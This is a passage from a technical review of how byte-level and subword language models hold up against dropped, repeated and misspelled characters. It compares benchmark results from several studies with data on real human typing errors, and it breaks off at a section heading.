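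After stage 1, the model reads bytes but still predicts tokens. Stage 2 replaces the token output with a decoder that predicts one byte at a time. The researchers first train this decoder alone, then the whole model. Stage 1 uses 30 billion bytes of ordinary web text, and stage 2 uses 95 billion.

### No gain in robustness

The noise test follows the procedure in *Byte Latent Transformer* and applies the usual five corruptions to HellaSwag without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last row.

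| | Llama, original | Llama, stage 1 | Llama, stage 2 | Qwen, original | Qwen, stage 1 | Qwen, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Dropping | 52.0 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Repetition | 49.1 | 48.7 | 43.2 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 42.4 |
| Antspeak | 46.6 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 57.0 | 45.5 |
| Random case | 53.8 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 59.3 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
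| Uppercase | 69.1 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Robustness score | 59.7 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.4 |

Converting Llama to read bytes did not make it more robust. After stage 1, it scored within half a point of the original on dropping and repetition, which is about one standard error on a test of this size. After stage 2, it did clearly worse on both. Qwen gained 2.1 points on dropping in stage 1, but after stage 2 it scored 6.5 points below the original on dropping and 14.4 below on Antspeak.

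The most surprising result is that stage 1 lowered the converted models' accuracy on uppercase text by more than 4 points. When *Dynamic Chunking* trained H-Net from scratch, uppercase text accounted for about four fifths of H-Net's lead over the subword model.

The training method probably explains much of this. Stage 1 trains the encoder and router to copy the tokenizer. If the tokenizer breaks "DOGHOUSE" into odd fragments, the encoder learns to produce the vectors for those fragments. With a perfect copy, the main network would receive exactly what it received in the original model, so noise would harm its performance just as much. Copying errors could make performance worse, especially on fragments that are rare in the training text.

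These models are therefore good evidence that byte input isn't enough for robustness, but they provide little evidence about a main network that learned from bytes throughout, because their own main layers still receive imitations of tokens.

Part of the further loss in stage 2 comes from predicting text rather than reading it. When only Llama's new decoder had been trained, the parts that read the input were the same as in stage 1, yet accuracy had fallen by 3.1 points on dropping, 4.4 on repetition and 16.5 on Antspeak, compared with 1.5 on clean text. When the endings are damaged, the new decoder has to assign probabilities to strings unlike anything it saw in training. Training the whole model then brought accuracy on Antspeak back to 48.6%, but accuracy on dropping and repetition did not recover.

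### Cuts at spaces

The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the router. In an example sentence they plotted, its cuts fell consistently on the byte just before a space. They argue that placing cuts there works on clean text but fails when dropping removes spaces or when Antspeak puts them around every letter.

The router does tend to cut before spaces, but this doesn't explain the accuracies well. Llama's stage 1 model beats the original on Antspeak and equals it on dropping, the two corruptions that should disrupt the router most. Its largest loss is on uppercase text, which keeps all its spaces in the right places. Dropping at 10% also removes only a tenth of the spaces, so the router can still find most word endings. The tokenizer itself mostly cuts before spaces, so a router that copies it should do the same.

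The researchers tried two remedies on the stage 1 Llama model. The first was further training on text without spaces, which forces the router to find words from their letters. The second was a penalty for cutting at spaces.

| | Stage 1 | Trained without spaces | Penalty for cutting at spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.9 | 72.6 | 58.5 |
| Dropping | 52.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
| Repetition | 48.7 | 48.2 | 41.3 |
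| Antspeak | 48.8 | 48.8 | 39.3 |
| Average of five corruptions | 53.3 | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| Robustness score | 59.1 | 59.4 | 56.9 |

Training without spaces raised accuracy on byte dropping by 1.7 points, which suggests that losing spaces does some harm. But it slightly lowered accuracy on repetition and capitals, so the average stayed the same. The robustness score rose only because clean accuracy fell.

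The penalty lowered accuracy on clean text by 14 points. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* describes the resulting router as "noise-invariant" because noise lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, compared with 19.6 before. The description is poor because the model answers fewer questions correctly than before under every corruption.

### Bolmo and the cost of a wrong cut

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted two other subword models, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B, by a similar method. They report no tests on dropped, repeated or otherwise corrupted text, but they show how much dividing text in the wrong place can hurt performance even when the text is clean.

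After the first stage of training, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 67.7% on HellaSwag when the original tokenizer supplied the cuts. With its own router, which agreed with the tokenizer on 99.2% of bytes, it scored 61.4%. Another version had to decide where each token ended without looking ahead. Although its router agreed with the tokenizer on 96.0% of bytes, using the router's cuts instead of the tokenizer's lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 41.8%.

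A main network that learned from tokens evidently depends heavily on receiving chunks like those it was trained on. It can learn to tolerate some errors, since the finished 1-billion-parameter Bolmo scores 67.0% after being trained as a whole. Noise could hurt converted models' performance if it makes the router disagree with the tokenizer, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. Supplying the tokenizer's cuts for corrupted text would show how much of the performance drop comes from the router.

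Bolmo's results also show how easily the effects of training can be mistaken for effects of byte input. On CUTE, the letter-editing benchmark, Olmo 3 7B scores 56.9% and Bolmo 7B scores 78.6%. The training text for the conversion included about 75 million tokens of similar exercises. When Minixhofer and colleagues gave Olmo 3 the same further training without converting it, its score rose to 72.9%, a gain about three quarters as large as Bolmo's.

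Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a model without any cuts. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, whose vocabulary already has an entry for each byte. They deleted the other entries, about 248,000, except for some special markers, and continued training, so every byte now passes through all the layers. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.8% at deleting a letter and from 21.2% to 44.2% at inserting one, but the converted model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed.

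This model has no router that could cut text in the wrong places, so comparing it with the original on text with dropped bytes would test byte input without that problem. Zhang and colleagues focused on exam questions, letter editing and speed. Their comparison also lacks the control used for Bolmo, because they did not train the original model further.

### Training on corrupted questions

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* also tests learnable noise, as the ByT5 tests did in 2021. The researchers used ten passes over corrupted HellaSwag training questions to fine-tune three versions of Llama: the original, the stage 1 model, and the model with a newly trained byte decoder. The table shows percent accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

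| | Subword original | Bytes in, tokens out | Bytes in, bytes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 73.6 | 71.4 → 70.9 |
| Dropping | 52.0 → 59.3 | 52.3 → 58.3 | 49.2 → 51.7 |
| Repetition | 49.1 → 58.6 | 48.7 → 56.4 | 44.4 → 50.6 |
| Antspeak | 46.6 → 46.6 | 48.8 → 56.1 | 32.3 → 55.6 |
| Random case | 53.8 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 56.4 | 48.1 → 60.7 |
| Uppercase | 69.1 → 64.1 | 64.8 → 67.7 | 63.4 → 64.7 |
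| Average of five corruptions | 54.1 → 57.2 | 53.3 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 56.7 |

After training, the subword model handled missing and repeated letters at least as well as the models that read bytes. It scored 1.0 point higher than the stage 1 model on dropping and 2.2 points higher on repetition, and it beat the model with byte output by about 8 points on both. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that training on noise can make a model robust to a chosen kind of noise.

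The stage 1 model has the highest average only because of Antspeak. Without it, the averages are 59.9% for the subword model and 59.7% for the stage 1 model.

### Is the vocabulary a hard limit?

The subword model's accuracy on Antspeak did not change, while both models that read bytes reached about 56%. The researchers call this a "hard bottleneck" caused by the fixed vocabulary.

Their own results provide the strongest evidence against a hard limit. The original Qwen3 4B, which also has a fixed vocabulary, scores 59.9% on Antspeak without any training on it, 3.8 points higher than the best byte reader after fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 also outscored the byte model on Antspeak in the *Byte Latent Transformer* test.

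A vocabulary limit would also be hard to explain in principle. Subword vocabularies contain single letters, so a tokenizer can represent "O W L" without losing information. The model has to learn that the three letters spell a word it normally receives as one token, which may be difficult but isn't impossible.

Some subword models can read text split into single-character tokens without having been trained on that format. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with undamaged text in *Broken Tokens?*. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. On HellaSwag, Qwen fell from 79.6% to 72.2%, while OLMo fell from 68.0% to 28.2%, close to chance.

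All three models had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Models without it often continued such text with misspelled nonsense, though this sometimes showed that they had understood the question. Zheng, Liu and their co-workers suggest that these models treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes and imitate them. This could also hurt a model on HellaSwag, where it must judge which text is likely to come next.

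Llama 3.2 3B did not improve on Antspeak, although it improved by more than 7 points on dropping. In 2021, fine-tuning on Antspeak also helped mT5 far less than it helped ByT5. Subword models may therefore learn Antspeak much more slowly than byte-level models do, at least from a modest number of examples.

The training settings may also have suited the subword model poorly. Its accuracy on uppercase text fell by 5 points even though it had just trained on uppercase text, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The researchers report one learning rate for all three models. Trying several rates, or many more Antspeak examples, would show whether 46.6% is a limit or the result of one training run.

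### Learning from tokens and bytes together

Another approach mixes the two kinds of input from the start of training. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on computer code, with 90% of the samples compressed and 10% left as raw bytes. Each sample was marked to show which form it was in. After training, the model runs on bytes alone. One version compressed the code with an ordinary tokenizer, and another with a small language model that uses fewer symbols for predictable text.

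Mixing bytes and tokens early in training worked much better than switching to bytes late. In a smaller experiment on ordinary English, a model trained only on tokens and then fine-tuned on bytes for 5,000 steps averaged 40.7% across nine benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for mixed training. The late switch also lowered the model's score when reading tokens from 51.5% to 37.2%. Plain fine-tuning apparently works less well than the careful vector matching used to convert Llama, though 5,000 steps is also much less training.

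To find out what makes a good compressor, Zheng and colleagues deleted 10% of the characters in 80,000 training samples and measured how much the compressed versions changed. Tokens may be more fragile than bytes, but they changed least of the compressed versions, while the output of gzip, a common file compressor, changed far more. A missing letter usually changes only the tokens near it, whereas in gzip the effects can spread through the file. Training on gzip's output also made the models worse at handling bytes.

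The robustness test was ReCode, a benchmark of programming problems altered without changing their meaning. The alterations fall into four groups: renamed functions, changed formatting, rewritten syntax and reworded descriptions. Each problem has five altered versions for every type of change, and a model earns credit only if it solves all five. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters on 164 problems, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

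| Model | Original problems solved | Robust pass rate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Bytes only | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Mixed, tokenizer as compressor | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |
| Mixed, small language model as compressor | 30.5% | 19.8% | 65% |

The tokenizer-based mixture solves as many original problems as the token model and about seven more (4.2 points) when the problems are altered. This gain is encouraging, but the test has too few problems for it to be strong evidence. The mixture leads the pure byte model by less than one problem. The paper concludes that mixed models "inherit and amplify" the robustness of byte-level models, but this holds only for the number of problems solved, since the pure byte model kept a larger share of its original performance.

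ReCode is also a very different test from dropping bytes. The models differed most on changes in formatting, such as spaces and indentation, which barely affected the models that read bytes. Rewritten syntax hurt all the models badly.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues added invisible characters, such as spaces and line breaks, to the end of each programming problem. The token model solved 34.2% of the problems with nothing added, 3.1% after one line break and none after two. Across the eight additions, the mixed model solved between 31.1% and 34.2%, and the byte model between 25.6% and 28.1%.

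The token model probably failed because its tokenizer usually joins a line break to the spaces that follow it, so a problem ending in a line break alone is unfamiliar input. Ending the problem with a line break and three spaces hardly lowered the model's score, with 33.5% solved, but using four spaces lowered it to 25.6%. Python code is commonly indented by four spaces, and many tokenizers attach the last one to the next word, so the model's input would normally end in three spaces before it generates that word.

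## Benchmarks built from typing errors and misspellings

Collecting people's real mistakes takes much more work than dropping or repeating bytes, which takes only a few lines of code. Machine translation researchers were comparing artificial noise with real misspellings four years before ByT5.

### Scrambled letters in translation

In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) tested German-to-English translation under three kinds of artificial noise: character swaps, flips that replace a letter with a random character, and scrambles that shuffle all the letters of a word except the first and last. They tested two systems, one that processed subword tokens and one that processed each word letter by letter.

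The table shows BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. For the columns marked "noise-trained", the researchers trained the systems further on a mixture of clean sentences and all three kinds of noise.

| Noise in the test text | Subword | Subword, noise-trained | Character | Character, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
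| Swaps, 5% | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Flips, 5% | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled words | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

The character system did better under every kind of noise, and training on noise barely reduced its performance on clean text. The subword system improved too but still did worse. In the ByT5 tests, by contrast, fine-tuning on dropped text brought mT5 almost level with ByT5 on XNLI.

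On a test that mixed clean and noisy sentences, the character system without noise training scored 21.1 BLEU, below the subword system's 21.9, but the 21.1 may be an error. The average of its scores on the separate parts, weighted by their share of the mixture, is about 25. A BLEU score on mixed text doesn't have to equal this average, but for both noise-trained systems it does, to within 0.1 points.

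Heigold and colleagues also trained models to label the grammatical form of English words, using one kind of noise in training and another in testing. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on flips. They concluded that a mismatch in the type of error can matter more than a mismatch in the amount.

### Misspellings collected from people

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested real errors as well as synthetic ones. They collected misspellings from French and German Wikipedia edits, texts by learners of German, and Czech essays by non-native speakers. In transcripts of TED talks, they replaced each word that had a listed misspelling with that misspelling. This altered 41% of the French test words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech.

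For comparison, they made artificial errors by swapping two inner letters of each word, scrambling words, or replacing one letter in every word with the letter on a neighbouring key. They tested three systems that translate into English. Nematus reads subword tokens, char2char reads and writes single characters, and charCNN combines the characters of each word into one vector. The table shows BLEU scores for systems trained on clean text.

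| | Clean | Swaps | Wrong key | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Taking input as characters did not protect the systems from either kind of noise. The wrong-key test looks harsher than the real errors partly because it damages every word, while the real errors affect only about half of them.

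The ranking of the systems also depends on the noise. With wrong-key typos, charCNN scored ten times as high as the subword system in German and five times as high in Czech. With errors made by people, it led by 3.3 points in German and trailed by 1.7 in Czech. The artificial test therefore greatly overstated the advantage of reading characters. The systems had different training data, so the gaps don't measure only the effect of reading characters, but this applies equally to both kinds of noise.

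Real typing and spelling errors lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spelling checker raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the checker made the translations slightly worse.

### Training on artificial errors

Belinkov and Bisk also trained charCNN on noisy text. These are its BLEU scores for German:

| Noise in training | Clean test | Wrong key | People's errors |
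|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words and wrong keys | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| People's errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on artificial noise almost solved the artificial test but hardly helped with real errors. Scores on real errors rose by 1.6 points in German and 1.3 in French, and fell by 1.5 in Czech.

The model trained on people's errors may have handled them well only because it memorized them. The researchers drew the training and test errors from the same lists, and the German list has only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The drop in performance on clean text supports this explanation. The researchers replaced every listed word in the training text with a misspelling, so the model had little chance to learn the correct forms, and it translated misspelled text better than correct text.

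Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors to see why the artificial noise had helped so little. Of these, 34% followed pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", which none of their types of artificial noise did.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a translation system on text with synthetic errors and tested it on real ones. During training, they left 60% of words unchanged and gave each of the others a single deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, using the four types equally often. The system built its word vectors from characters.

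| Source language | Clean text | People's errors | People's errors, after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 39.6 | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 27.5 | 16.6 | 18.9 |

Artificial noise recovered half the lost BLEU in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and changed scores on clean text by less than a point.

Deletion helped most, raising the German score on real errors by 4.9 points when used alone, compared with 2.5 for insertion and 1.6 for swaps. Substitution alone lowered the score by 0.5. The full mixture gained 10.9 points, and leaving out deletion removed 8.4 of them. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which teaches the model not to rely on exact positions. These results are the best evidence that dropping characters has something in common with real misspelling, though they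 come from one type of character-level model.

The gains are large only when the text is full of errors. Training on noise added 10.9 points when 39% of the German words were misspelled, but only 0.2 when 2.4% were. It also made little difference on Reddit posts, raising the score by 0.5 points from French to English and lowering it by 0.5 in the other direction. Those posts differ from standard text more through slang, new words and shortened forms, such as "catho" for "catholique", than through misspellings, and random edits don't imitate these features. All these systems are old, and later translation models handle noisy text much better.

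### Typing errors simulated from keyboards

Lists of real errors cover few words and languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates typing with a program called MulTypo, which works in four steps.

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
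2. For each typo, it picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, then halves that word's weight so that errors spread out.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and the weights rise steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
4. It inserts a letter with probability 15.25%, or deletes, replaces or transposes letters with probability 28.25% each.

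Replacements and insertions use the keys immediately to the left and right of the intended one on each language's keyboard layout. Transpositions swap neighbouring letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. Unlike byte dropping and byte repetition, the program leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or in words, so that a typo can't change the right answer to a sum.

In the eight-word sentence "The owl slept all night in the doghouse", a typo rate of 10% produces one typo, 40% produces three and 70% produces six. Because longer words attract more typos, Zhao and colleagues made a word's chance of being picked proportional to the square root of its length, so "doghouse" is twice as likely to be picked first as "in". Uniform dropping favours long words even more. On average, it deletes four times as many letters from "doghouse" as from "in", because the word is four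 times as long.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked human in sentences altered by MulTypo and in sentences with random edits. English readers judged 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for random edits. MulTypo's errors were judged significantly more natural in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic.

The study tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The languages were Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. The tasks were XNLI, reading comprehension, exam questions, school arithmetic and translation, though not every task covered every language. Each prompt contained three worked examples, which also had typos but gave correct answers.

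### Inference and arithmetic

Qwen's accuracy on XNLI hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. Its accuracy on MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages, fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

These results are for different typo rates, but the tasks also differ in how accurately the model must read the text. At a 10% rate, a ten-word sentence contains one typo, and the model can often choose among XNLI's three labels without the damaged word. An arithmetic problem requires an exact number, and misreading one relationship can make the answer wrong. If a problem depends on five facts and the model reads each one correctly 92.5% of the time, it reads all five correctly 68% of the time, about the share of its accuracy that Qwen kept. The researchers also limited written solutions to 200 tokens, so some wrong answers may be unfinished solutions.

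Guessing makes natural-language inference look more robust to typos than it is, because random answers score about 33% on XNLI but almost nothing on MGSM, an arithmetic benchmark. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, the accuracy of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI and from 53.8% to 38.8% on MGSM. These drops are similar in percentage points, but the model lost 56% of its above-chance accuracy on XNLI and only 28% on MGSM.

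Larger models were often more robust. With 10% typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. Qwen models showed no such trend. Neither instruction tuning nor adding more examples to the prompt made the models less sensitive to typos, though instruction tuning raised scores on clean text.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models are more robust in English and other languages with Latin script. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. But these averages cover different tasks in different languages. Bengali has the arithmetic test but not XNLI, and Greek has XNLI but not the arithmetic test, so the choice of tasks may account for some of the differences between languages.

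### Real, simulated and random errors on the same model

The study also compared MulTypo with random edits and with real errors from Wikipedia, using the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in English, German, French and Hindi. The Wikipedia errors came from the collection that other researchers had used to test mT5, Falcon and BLOOM. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | XNLI, 10% | XNLI, 40% | XNLI, 70% | MGSM, 10% | MGSM, 40% | MGSM, 70% |
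|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia errors | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

On XNLI, whether the errors were real or random made little difference at the two lower rates, so random edits predict the effect of real errors quite well for this task.

On MGSM, random edits and Wikipedia errors hurt performance far more than MulTypo did. One possible reason is that MulTypo never alters numbers. The paper describes the random edits as the same four operations without the keyboard rules, but doesn't specify whether they also leave numbers unchanged. If they do change numbers, many of the altered problems have different answers, and much of the gap comes from those changed answers rather than from how realistic the typos are. The Wikipedia collection also includes edits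 that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which could change a problem's answer.

Zhao and colleagues say MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two, but in their results it was the mildest of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks. They suggest that models handle MulTypo's typos well because the training text contains similar ones. That would not explain why errors people made on Wikipedia did more harm than MulTypo's in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

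### How many errors people leave

Volunteers who copy text leave far fewer errors than robustness tests usually insert. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 168,960 people each typed 15 English sentences, nearly all on physical keyboards. The finished text had an average error rate of 1.17% of characters. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports a rate of 2.3% for 37,370 volunteers.

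The table applies these rates to the 40-character owl sentence.

| Source of errors | Expected number in the sentence |
|---|---|
| People at a keyboard | 0.5 |
| People on a mobile device | 0.9 |
| MulTypo at 10% | 1 |
| MulTypo at 70% | 6 |
| Dropping at 10% | 4 |
| Repetition at 20% | 8 letters repeated |

MulTypo's lowest error rate is close to that of people typing on a phone. Byte dropping at 10% makes about eight times as many errors as an average person at a keyboard, and byte repetition at 20% makes about 17 times as many. A 10% rate in MulTypo is not directly comparable to a 10% rate in byte dropping, because MulTypo's rate is per word and byte dropping's is per character.

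Error rates also vary much more between people than between passages corrupted with uniform noise, which all receive about the same amount of damage. In the keyboard study, the standard deviation between typists was 1.43 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Most people left few errors and some left many. A model's average score on uniformly corrupted text is therefore a poor guide to how well it would serve the worst typists. The volunteers were also copying correct text, whereas people writing their own sentences make additional mistakes because they don't know how to spell a word.

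### Which letters go wrong

The most common typing error is substituting a wrong letter for the right one, which dropping and repetition never do. Dhakal and colleagues analysed a sample of 783 typists, counting both corrected and uncorrected mistakes. The error rates were 1.65% for substitutions, 0.80% for omissions and 0.67% for insertions. Dropping at 10% therefore omits letters more than 12 times as often as these typists did, even before they made corrections.

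When typists hit the wrong letter, it is usually close to the right one on the keyboard. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, reanalysed a collection of 60,000 substitution errors from 1928. In 43% of them the typist had hit the next key in the same row, and in 15% a neighbouring key in the same column. Another 10% were mirror-image errors, in which the typist used the correct finger of the wrong hand, as when "d" replaces "k". If the wrong letters were random, at most 8% of substitutions would land on a same-row neighbour, since a letter has at most two such neighbours among the other 25.

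Same-row neighbours accounted for 59% of substitutions by beginners and 31% by professionals. MulTypo takes all its replacements from the same row, so it matches beginners more closely than professionals but exaggerates the share of same-row errors for both.

Typing errors also depend on the position in the word. Grudin found that skilled typists rarely omitted the first letter and most often omitted one of the next few, whereas uniform dropping is as likely to delete the first letter as any other. This may matter for a subword model, because an error near the end of a word can leave a familiar beginning for the tokenizer to match, while dropping the first letter turns "night" into "ight".

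Word frequency is harder to compare. Uniform noise corrupts words regardless of their frequency, and Grudin's frequency counts are for letters. They show that typists tend to replace a rare letter with a more common neighbour. Lists of real errors can heavily favour common words. Belinkov and Bisk's German list, for example, has only 1,344 words but matched 40% of the words in the test. This could make the test harder or easier for subword models. A typo in a common word usually breaks up a whole-word token, but a large training collection also contains many misspellings of common words for the model to learn from.

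### Errors that writers notice

A model mostly receives the errors that remain after people have corrected their text. To study how these differ from the errors people correct, Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded keystrokes while people described pictures. They extracted 44,104 English errors that the writers had corrected with the backspace key and compared them with 10,608 misspellings from published lists of common errors.

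Substitutions dominated among the corrected errors, while deletions were the most common type in the lists. People apparently overlook a missing letter more easily than a wrong one. Byte dropping is therefore more realistic than the raw counts of typing slips suggest, at least in the type of error it produces.

Errors at the beginning and end of words were more common among the corrected errors than in the lists, where most errors were in the middle. In the keystroke records, a missing first letter was the most common deletion that people corrected, which conflicts with Grudin's finding about first letters. But both studies suggest that first-letter errors should be rare in finished text. MulTypo follows this pattern for first letters but gives the last letter the highest weight, although people often catch errors there.

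Omitting one of two identical letters, as in "tomorow", was especially common in the lists but not among the corrected errors. Such omissions are hard to see and barely hinder reading. Writers also tended to overlook a wrong vowel, as in "visable", more than a wrong consonant, as in "eazy". Dropping deletes every letter with the same probability, so it produces errors that are easier to notice and more disruptive than those writers usually leave in their text.

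The published lists used in these comparisons include words that people misspell because they don't know the correct form, and a writer can't correct such an error even after noticing the word. The lists also record which misspellings exist but not how often each occurs. Baba and Suzuki therefore show a difference between two collections of errors, and whether writers notice their errors is only one possible cause.

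Byte repetition is less realistic than byte dropping. A writer who typed "niiiighttt" by accident would almost certainly notice it. Grudin notes that typists detect most errors within a letter or two. People stretch words on purpose, as in "sooo", but they usually stretch one letter in one word for emphasis, while the test repeats letters throughout the sentence.

### The objection that artificial noise is unrealistic

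Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* that the cases in which character models have beaten subword models may seem niche or "unrealistic", and give ByT5's synthetic noise as an example of the latter.

One study compared ByT5, which reads bytes, with mT5 on ordinary translation. After fine-tuning on 250,000 German–English sentence pairs, the Large version of ByT5 scored 56.8 and mT5 scored 54.7 on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. With only 400 pairs, ByT5 led by up to 10 points. On COMET, another measure, the two models did not differ significantly at 250,000 pairs. This kind of test can show any benefit of byte input without corrupting the text.

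The typing studies support the objection, because the usual corruption rates are many times higher than real error rates and the pattern of errors is different. Xue and colleagues justified their noise partly by citing typos and other things that people do online. The objection applies to that reasoning too, since a test meant to represent users' mistakes should resemble them.

A stress test can also be used to isolate the cause of a drop in performance. Heigold and colleagues called synthetic data "clearly suboptimal" but used it because it was easy to produce and let them control the type and number of errors. With that control, researchers can test one kind of change at a time, as the uppercase test does for capitals. A list of real misspellings mixes omissions, phonetic spellings and grammatical mistakes, so a drop in performance on it could come from any of them.

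With half an error per sentence, two models' scores may differ by less than the benchmark's sampling error. A higher error rate makes the difference large enough to measure, but the models may rank differently at a lower rate.

Edman, Sarti and colleagues also used an artificial test to isolate one skill, copying unfamiliar names. They replaced proper nouns in German sentences with random letters. After fine-tuning on 400 pairs, ByT5 copied 91% of these strings correctly and mT5 copied 25%. Random strings differ from real names, but they ensured that the models couldn't rely on having seen the names before.

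The reply is therefore valid when the question is whether a model depends on intact tokens, but not when someone uses the size of the loss to predict how much typos will affect real users.

### What each test predicts about the other

Dropping characters gives some indication of how a model will handle real misspellings, since training on deletions helped Karpukhin's system handle them, but it overstates the damage. mT5-Large lost 23% of its XNLI accuracy when Xue and colleagues dropped characters only at test time, while mT5 models lost an average of 2.27% on real errors. The tasks and model sizes differ, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold gap.

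Tests with artificial noise also don't reliably show how much reading characters or bytes will help. In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, they overstated the advantage in German and made the wrong model look better in Czech. With Gupta and colleagues' phonetic misspellings, ByT5's performance likewise dropped less than mT5's on one task and more on another.

There is even less evidence on repetition, because none of these studies of real errors tests stretched words separately. Accidental repetition is also so easy to notice that most finished text doesn't contain it. A model's score under repetition therefore probably predicts how well it handles stretched words such as "sooo" better than how well it handles typos.

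Robustness to typing errors doesn't reliably predict robustness to other corruption either. Training on people's errors lowered charCNN's German score under wrong keys from 6.4 to 4.8 and under swaps from 9.3 to 8.2, so learning to handle those errors didn't help with these other kinds. Qwen's steady XNLI score at a 10% typo rate is also weak evidence of how it would handle byte dropping at 10%, which makes about four times as many edits. MulTypo at 40% to 70% is closer to that number of edits.

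A direct test would compare how the same models rank on text with dropped letters and on text with real misspellings, using the same number of edits per sentence. TokSuite, a set of otherwise matched models with different tokenizers, comes closer to this by including tests with typing errors.

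## Models with different tokenizers under the same noise

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ almost only in their tokenizers. One takes bytes as input and uses the 259-entry vocabulary of ByT5, but not ByT5's design or training. The other 13 use existing tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to about 256,000 entries, such as those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

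### How the models were matched

Each model has the same design as Llama 3.2 1B and about a billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables. The models also start from the same values. The researchers merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each entry one starting vector, so "owl" begins with the same vector in every model that has a token for it. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

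The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, which amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the Gemma 2 version. On TokSuite's web page for the byte model, the researchers write that it processed more raw text than the others, which contradicts their own measurements. To check whether the amount of text mattered, they retrained four subword models on identical text, and average robustness hardly changed. The byte model wasn't one of the four, so training on less text may still have hurt its performance.

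The test consists of very easy questions with four options each, such as "The capital of France is". For each question, over 70% of the models chose correctly when the text was clean. Native speakers translated 40 general questions from English into the other four languages and wrote altered versions by hand. They usually altered only the question, so the models could still read the options.

### How the byte model ranks

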